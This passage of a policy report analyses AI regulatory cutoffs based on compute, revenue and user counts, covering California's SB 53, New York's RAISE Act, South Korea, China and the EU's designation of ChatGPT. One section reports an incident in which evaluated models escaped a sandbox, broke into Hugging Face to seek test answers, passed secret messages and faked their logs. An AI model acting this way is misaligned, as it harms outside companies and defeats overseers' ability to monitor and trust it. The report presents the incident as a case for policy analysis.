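6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

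The two estimates differ by a factor of four and fall on opposite sides of the American line. Nesov inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic charges for it and how efficiently its chips might run, and several combinations of size and efficiency fit the same prices. A state official who had to rely on public information would face the same difficulty. The uncertainty would not matter under the European cutoff of 10^25, since both estimates are far above it.

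The disclosure covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts also show three internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The amount of compute used for these internal models is unknown. It matters because, according to a California Legislature summary of SB 53, large frontier developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of frontier models. This duty does not apply to a powerful internal model that falls below 10^26 operations.

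According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might soon need no more compute than an unmonitored cluster can supply. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and this year's improvements in methods save about two-thirds of that, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. If those guesses are right, the American line would by luck be in about the right place for a model like Fable 5.0 for now, but one more improvement of the same kind would put such a model well below it.

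The charts came with a proposal for a different measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set common limits based on pretraining loss. This loss is a model's error in predicting text after the main stage of training. A developer with better methods reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so a limit on loss would have reflected the efficiency gains that a limit on operations misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

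### The breach at Hugging Face

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested California's law. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. According to KQED, citing the company's own description, the models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to gain wider privileges, and moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.

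The models then reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to the test. They broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials and took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own evaluation. OpenAI later said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released.

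An outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research added details in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

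SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. "Threshold" could refer to either the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model or the level of harm that defines an incident, and people have since blamed both. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the compute cutoff alone had left the hack outside regulation.

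The law's own definition of an incident is enough to settle most of this. It has four branches, and each of them presupposes a frontier model:

| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury | No reported theft of OpenAI's parameters, and no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | Nothing close to that scale |
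| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three answers would be the same even for a model that had used 10^28 operations. The fourth is less clear. KQED reads the exemption for tests as covering OpenAI's evaluation. But that evaluation was designed to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the models to escape, hide messages or falsify logs. A strict regulator could argue that the test was not meant to provoke the deception that happened during it. The regulator would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings when Snow testified.

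The narrowness was deliberate. A September analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) lists late amendments to SB 53, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If a loss of control without injury had remained reportable, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the breach did not qualify.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That bill did not require an injury before an incident became reportable, and its reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm. But it used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53, plus a $100 million cost test. Wiener can therefore be right only if the models were above the compute threshold, in which case only the incident definition kept the breach out of SB 53. If McCandlish is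 right, the models were below the threshold, and SB 1047 would have missed the breach too.

OpenAI, like its competitors, does not disclose its compute figures, and McCandlish concedes that Anthropic does not know how other developers train their models. The breach may therefore have fallen outside both definitions. Either way, a cutoff of 10^25 with the same incident definition would have left OpenAI with no clear duty to report, because the figures that mattered here were the ones for deaths, injuries and damage.

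OpenAI evidently agreed. In August it asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wanted developers to watch for behaviour that could get past another company's security controls and expose its confidential information. That description closely matches the Hugging Face breach. The amendments would change when a model is covered and what counts as an incident, but not the compute cutoff.

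### California's plan to widen the law

In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November. The report recommends changing both who is covered and what they must report, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

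The proposal would expand incident reporting and require verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down. These measures directly address the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. The state would also set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing through training, development and release. Taken literally, the baseline would have no compute cutoff, so it would apply to the Claude models below 10^26 operations as much as to a start-up adapting somebody else's model.

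Such a broad scope would cover the models that a threshold wrongly leaves out, but it would also cover many that don't need regulating. Whether that is acceptable depends on how demanding the baseline is. A duty to report a model that breaks into another company costs nothing until a break-in happens, so there is little reason to exempt small developers. Independent testing at every stage is expensive, and if lawmakers want to spare small firms and harmless models, they will again need some kind of cutoff, perhaps a different one for each duty.

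The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first advice on the definition of a frontier model is due in the same weeks, which will give the legislature a clear opportunity to reconsider the 10^26 threshold. The legislature will also have to find out who complies with the current law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

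### A federal line at 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued that regulation of large AI developers should cover their models from 10^25 operations upward, a tenth of the figure it accepted in California. According to IT之家, McCandlish says a line at 10^26 can miss very capable models, including Anthropic's own, because much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms. That progress may speed up as AI does more of the research itself, even if training runs hardly grow. Besides the lower threshold, McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

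The proposal became the subject of a public dispute after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal AI safety legislation in late November. David Sacks replied on 30 November with the warning about costs for smaller developers. According to EconoTimes, he also argued that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, so a cutoff at 10^25 would be about 100 times too low for rules aimed at the frontier.

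McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the objection about scale. If some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the proposed limit. Sacks may still be right about the largest training runs. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big model, whose training the company has postponed until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

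The complaint about start-ups depends on which developers a lower line would add. A company with a model above 10^26, as Anthropic apparently has, is already a frontier developer under the state laws, and a lower line would cover more of its models. A large company whose best model is between 10^25 and 10^26 would be newly covered. A start-up with a model in that range would be covered too if the rule applied to everyone, but not under Anthropic's version, which is limited to large developers. A developer whose models are all below 10^25 would not be affected.

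Few companies disclose enough to be placed in these groups. The four below published a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the compute for the main training run. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer at the frontier.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Between the two lines |
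| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Between the two lines |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below both |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below both |

The two models that a tenfold cut would have added came from Meta and Nvidia, which are among the richest companies in the world. DeepSeek and Moonshot, much smaller firms known for getting strong results cheaply, were below even the 10^25 line by a factor of three. Four models are not a representative sample, and Mistral may be the kind of company Sacks has in mind. Still, the table suggests that small developers often use less compute too, and that a line at 10^25 is most likely to miss efficient small developers.

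By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of 10^25 operations would now cost about $3.5 million, which many venture-funded companies can afford. Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound for these companies. If compliance cost a hypothetical $1 million per covered model, it would add more than a quarter to the expense of a start-up that spent $3.5 million on its only training run, while a laboratory with ten covered models would pay $10 million out of revenues in the billions.

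McCandlish answers that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden others, but it doesn't answer the argument about fixed costs, because a company can have the most models covered by a rule and still find the compliance costs easiest to pay.

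The restriction to large developers does meet the worry about burdening start-ups, provided that Congress defines "large" in a way that leaves them out. California's legislators had the same worry and were adding a revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. With such a test, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would mainly cover more models from companies that already have compliance staff, along with a few large firms whose models had stayed below the higher line. But a start-up with a dangerous model at 5 × 10^25 operations would remain outside the rule, which is the case California's legislators warned about in SB 53.

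## Cutoffs set by a developer's revenue or spending

California's SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The cutoff applies only to companies with a model above 10^26 operations, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and no such model has no duties under the law.

### What changes at $500 million

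A frontier developer with revenue below the cutoff still has some duties. The table follows the enacted text as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Subject | Every frontier developer must | A large one must also |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Publish basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators |
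| Safety planning | – | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| Internal use of models | – | Send the state summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | – |
| Public statements | Avoid materially false claims about catastrophic risk | Avoid them about its compliance with the framework |
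| Whistleblowers | Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Run an anonymous internal channel for reports |

The basic facts in the second column are roughly what a company would put on a product page. Enforcement differs even more than the duties do. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer of either size.

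The act defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue is therefore large if it belongs to a group with $2 billion in sales, but not if it is independent and has raised $2 billion from investors, because investment isn't revenue. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that affiliates could include major investors. That seems right for an investor that controls the company, but a minority stake without control should not count.

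### How $100 million became $500 million

Until July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer by compute alone. An Assembly committee then added a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules, but gave no calculation to support it. The draft counted only the developer's own revenue, so a large corporate group could have kept its laboratory below the threshold by putting it in a separate subsidiary.

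By early September, the bill set the figure at $500 million and included the affiliates clause. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns." Senator Wiener had said in late August that he was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes the lighter duties below $500 million partly to the industry's requests.

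It is less clear who chose the number. Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had discussed the amendments, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". Industry pressure explains why the figure went up, but none of these accounts explains why it was set at $500 million rather than $250 million or $1 billion.

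Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to any size test. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that SB 53 should address a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited the governor's expert group, which had warned that ordinary company-size thresholds miss small developers with powerful models and catch huge firms that are only trying out AI. SB 53 also has a compute test, so it doesn't catch those huge firms. It can still miss small developers with powerful models, but the trade groups' example, DeepSeek, is a poor one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold, so the law would not have covered the company whatever its revenue.

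The amendments also changed the revenue test, which in July determined whether a developer had any duties and in the final law determines only how many it has.

| Annual revenue of a developer with a model above 10^26 | July draft, with the $100 million test | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | Full duties | Full duties |

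The full duties became lighter, mainly because legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. But the final law is stricter than the July draft for the smallest frontier developers.

### Who was between the two figures

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the $500 million cutoff exempted all but the largest companies. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 covered only five companies when the governor signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The newspaper put the annual revenues of the companies the law targets in the billions, so they would have exceeded a $100 million cutoff as well. No developer can be shown to have escaped the full duties because legislators chose the higher figure.

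The choice between the two revenue figures makes no difference to a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue, because it is below both. Neither revenue cutoff may apply to Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the DeepSeek and Moonshot models for which compute can be calculated are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The nearest real case is Anthropic a year earlier. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year, according to the investment firm InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If growth was steady in percentage terms, revenue for the whole year was roughly:

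($1,000 million − $87 million) ÷ ln(1,000 ÷ 87) ≈ $370 million

This is a rough estimate from a secondary source, but it is compatible with a Fortune report that Anthropic's expected run rate of close to $10 billion by the end of 2025 would be more than ten times what the company generated in 2024. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been a large developer under a $100 million test but not under a $500 million test, provided it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by then. The law took effect in January 2026, when the relevant revenue was that of 2025, which was far above both figures.

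### New York's cost test

Besides setting a $100 million cost test for a single model, New York's original RAISE Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models, as Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

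Gluck points out that cost and revenue tests can cover different companies. Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion, has no revenue and spends $150 million on computing power for a single model above 10^26 operations. It would have had to comply with New York's original act, but in California it has only the basic duties. Now suppose a software company with $2 billion in sales trains a model just above 10^26 operations, which now costs about $35 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. That company would have been outside New York's original act but has California's full duties.

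Spending better indicates what a company is building, while revenue better indicates whether it can keep paying for compliance. The Department of Technology's yearly advice on SB 53's definitions is meant to keep the "large" category matched to "well-resourced" developers. The revenue test misses a laboratory with $3 billion in the bank but little revenue, even though such a laboratory is plainly well-resourced.

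### Regulating companies by their research budgets

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and replace the compute test with a spending test. The law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. It is nearly thirty times the present cost of a 10^26 training run, so only companies with large staffs and many experiments would reach it.

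They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse proxy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time to think. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A spending test would also avoid most disputes over whether failed runs and synthetic data count, because the company paid for both.

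Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. A company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is especially dangerous alone. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can concentrate on the product because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory.

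A company-based rule also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models, with extra reports for major decisions in between.

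SB 53 came close to this approach in July 2025. That draft required a large developer to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model, including those below 10^26 operations. The September amendments exempted models below that threshold. Under the July wording, Anthropic would have had to publish reports on its 2026 Claude models below the threshold if it had also trained at least one model above it. For Anthropic, that exemption mattered more than the increase in the dollar cutoff from $100 million to $500 million.

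One objection is that companies could split their research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less convincing for a partnership between independent firms that share the cost.

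Under-inclusion is a harder problem. The rule would not cover a laboratory that built a dangerous model on $300 million a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for those models. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, since new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to have a company-based rule, but not to rely on it alone.

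### Checking the figures and keeping them current

Revenue is the easiest of the three measures to audit. Companies already calculate it for their tax returns and investors, and outside accountants check the figures of listed companies. The main thing left to dispute is which affiliates to include.

Opinions differ more about compute. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* calls it relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, while Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to adopt different rules for counting it, so a model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Both have a point, since a developer can log how long its chips ran, but the law still has to define which hours count. Outsiders also rarely see the log.

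Company accounts often include a figure for research and development spending, but it may not separate general-purpose AI from other work. The same chips may also both train models and serve customers, so someone has to decide how much of their cost counts as research. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a company with $1.1 billion in AI spending could argue that $200 million of it went on narrow tools that don't count. If a test is based on the market cost of compute, like the one in SB 1047, developers also need to know the market price to know where the line is, as the blogger thezvi noted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

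SB 53 does not index its $500 million cutoff to inflation. With inflation at 3% a year, the cutoff would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so it would slowly come to cover somewhat smaller companies. The industry is growing much faster than inflation. At Anthropic's 2024 pace, a company's run rate goes from $100 million to $500 million in about eight months. The fivefold increase in the cutoff that legislators negotiated in 2025 would delay such a company's full duties by a year at most, since the test uses whole calendar years.

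For a company growing that fast, using last year's revenue can matter as much as the cutoff. If the estimate of $370 million for 2024 is right, Anthropic would have counted as a smaller developer throughout 2025 under the $500 million test, while its run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion. A test based on the most recent quarter would have reclassified it within months.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based cutoff to need fewer revisions than a compute cutoff, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. The leading companies have changed little, but their finances have changed quickly. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its annual revenue run rate had passed $47 billion, about 47 times the figure at the end of 2024. Such growth puts the leaders further above a fixed cutoff, so they remain covered. The cutoff would need revising if smaller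 companies' budgets also grew, because a $1 billion threshold could then cover many firms that are far from the frontier.

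## Cutoffs set by the number of users

A free service can reach millions of people while earning almost nothing, so a revenue test may miss it. Some legislators base cutoffs on the number of users instead. The cutoffs in four such laws range from 100,000 monthly users in China to 45 million in the European Union. This is a 450-fold difference, compared with a tenfold difference between the compute thresholds, but the laws count different things and impose different duties on services that reach the cutoff.

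| Law | Cutoff | Share of the population | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | 10% | A tenth of the EU's population |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act decree | 1 million daily users | About 2% | Resembles a test in the country's privacy law |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 1 million monthly visitors or users | About 2.5%, if only Californians count | No reason in the text |
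| China's rules on human-like AI services | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | 0.07% or 0.007% | No reason in the text |

### A tenth of the European Union

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The act's preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 76*, describes this as an "operational threshold" equal to 10% of the Union's population. The European Commission must adjust the figure if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (November 2025) put the increase since 2020 at only 2.7 million people, or about 0.6%, so the threshold remains at 45 million.

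Of the four figures, this one has the clearest reasoning behind it, but that reasoning only explains why the cutoff should follow the population, not why a service becomes a risk to society at a tenth of the population rather than a twentieth or a fifth. Because users are counted across the whole Union, a social network used by every person in Poland, about 37 million people, and by nobody elsewhere would stay below the cutoff, although it could do great damage to a Polish election.

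The Commission's report concludes that the threshold is "well calibrated", mainly because it has covered many services of many kinds. That is weak evidence for the exact value, since a cutoff of 40 or 50 million would have covered most of the same services. Amazon challenged the premise of the threshold, arguing that marketplaces do not pose systemic risks merely because they are large. It had published a figure above 45 million for its online store, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025). The EU's General Court dismissed the case in November 2025.

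### South Korea's three size tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under its enforcement decree, a foreign AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three tests, as set out by the law firm Shin & Kim:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
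- at least one million daily users in South Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year

The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, converts the two revenue figures to $662 million and $6.6 million. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the AI revenue test is new, but the tests for total revenue and number of users resemble those in South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. The user figure therefore seems to come from a law about personal data.

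The AI revenue test is by far the easiest to meet. A company that charges $20 a month reaches $6.6 million a year with about 27,500 subscribers. Raising the user cutoff from one million to two million would only affect companies with between one and two million daily users in South Korea that met neither revenue test. A young company with a popular free app might fit that description, but few others would.

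IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that these cutoffs shield all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the trillion-won test but seems wrong for the $6.6 million one. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* says the $6.6 million test counts only domestic sales, a limit that does not appear in Shin & Kim's summary. Even if only domestic sales count, $6.6 million in Korean sales does not make a company one of the largest.

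The duty is light in any case. The representative answers government inquiries and handles safety reports, and a company that fails to appoint one faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government has also promised to wait at least a year before collecting fines. A company fined for ignoring a corrective order must appoint a representative regardless of its size.

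The decree sets a separate compute threshold, 10^26 operations, for the act's safety duties on the largest models. BSA, a software industry association, had asked the government not to base a threshold on cumulative compute alone. The compute threshold is meant to identify powerful models, and the size tests to identify foreign companies that the government needs to be able to contact.

### China's low number and California's unclear one

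China's rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, such as virtual companions. They took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial regulator once it has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These figures did not change between the December 2025 draft, which Huanqiu published, and the final text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

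The new rules give no reason for either figure. Chinese regulators had used one million before, in a 2022 rule requiring a security review of internet platforms that hold more than a million users' personal data and want to list their shares abroad. The new rules don't mention that precedent, so regulators may have chosen one million again only because it is a round number.

The exact figures matter less than they seem to, because a provider must also carry out an assessment when it launches the service, however few users it has. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), advises companies to carry out this assessment before the launch. A cutoff of 200,000 monthly users instead of 100,000 would delay a growing provider's next assessment, but the regulator would already know about the service. Fines start at about $1,500 and reach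 about $30,000 if a violation harms someone's life or health.

The definition of the service changed more than the numbers did, and that made more difference than any plausible change to the user figures would have. Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the draft covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots, and called the question critical. The law firm Han Kun (2025) found the user threshold easy to apply, but was unsure whether a chatbot that only discussed facts would be covered. The final rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A question-answering service with 50 million users and no such interaction is therefore outside the rules, while a virtual-partner app needs an assessment before it has any users.

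California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, has a gap in its definition of a user. Governor Newsom signed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026. The act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. Providers must embed hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer a free tool for detecting those marks. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of non-compliance could cost about $1.8 million.

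The act does not specify whether the million users must be in California. Suppose an image generator has three million monthly users worldwide, 5% of them in the state. Its user count is three times the cutoff if everyone is included, but only 150,000 if the cutoff applies to Californians alone. The two counts differ by a factor of twenty, which is more than legislators would probably have disagreed about the number itself.

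### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The best-documented case of an AI service crossing a user cutoff is ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. Every six months, OpenAI has to publish the average number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT search, which lets the chatbot look things up on the web.

| Reporting period | Monthly users in the EU | Compared with 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| To October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.25 times |
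| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.92 times |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. ChatGPT Search was 3.7 million users short of the cutoff in the spring of 2025 and 75 million above it six months later.

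OpenAI published its figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials were assessing the information and had to judge language models case by case, GDN Online reported. In February, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026 (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, 2026). The Commission missed that target and was still working on the question when OpenAI reported about 159 million users in late April, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

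The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, a little over ten months after OpenAI had reported passing the user threshold. OpenAI then had four months, until January 2027, to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and interference with elections. It must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of its advertisements.

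These duties are much heavier than South Korea's. In 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplaces Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million under the same act, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

### Why no plausible cutoff would have changed the outcome

Only a cutoff above 159.1 million users, or about 35% of the EU's population, would have excluded ChatGPT in August 2026. That cutoff would also have excluded Microsoft's search engine Bing, at 119 million, and left only Google covered, which would have been odd for a law on very large search engines.

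A different number could have changed the timing. If ChatGPT search grew at a steady percentage rate between the spring and autumn figures of 2025, each doubling took

6 months × ln 2 ÷ ln(120.4 ÷ 41.3) ≈ 3.9 months

A cutoff of 90 million would therefore have delayed the crossing by about four months. But OpenAI reports only twice a year, so the October 2025 report would still have been the first above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 40 million, the first report above it would have come six months earlier.

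The Commission's deliberations took longer than any of these differences. It had moved much faster with the online retailer Shein, which it designated as a platform two months after Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024. Shein was plainly running a marketplace, but ChatGPT was harder to classify. The strict duties apply only to online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public, and to search engines, which let people search "in principle, all websites". A chatbot that answers from what it learned in training neither spreads users' content to the public nor searches websites.

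The Commission's solution was to call ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine, lawyers who had argued for this approach in 2023, write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that both OpenAI and the Commission had treated ChatGPT as a search engine for the act's general duties since 2024. The basic classification therefore can't explain the whole delay. It was probably harder to decide how much of ChatGPT would come under the strict rules along with its search function.

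That question is still partly open. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, although most conversations need no web search. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The Commission drew a clearer boundary for WhatsApp. According to WKZO, it counted the 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public, and left out private messaging. For OpenAI, whether the risk assessment covers every conversation or only web searches matters far more than whether the cutoff is 45 or 90 million.

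The definition would matter even more for a chatbot that could not search the web. It might have 200 million European users and still be neither a search engine nor a platform, in which case no user cutoff in the act would apply to it.

Other services are close enough to the cutoff that its exact value determines whether they are designated. The gaming platform Roblox, designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users, and the discussion site Reddit declared 57.2 million. The pornography site XNXX is listed at exactly 45 million. A cutoff of 60 million would have left out all three, as well as WhatsApp's Channels. The Commission can also lift a designation when a service shrinks, as it did for the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025.

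### Who counts as a user

Under the Digital Services Act, a person counts as an active user of a search engine if they submit at least one query a month and see results from the web. Somebody who asks ChatGPT to write a poem doesn't count unless the chatbot searches the web to do it. Since OpenAI's software often decides whether to search, a design change could raise or lower the official user count without changing how many people use ChatGPT.

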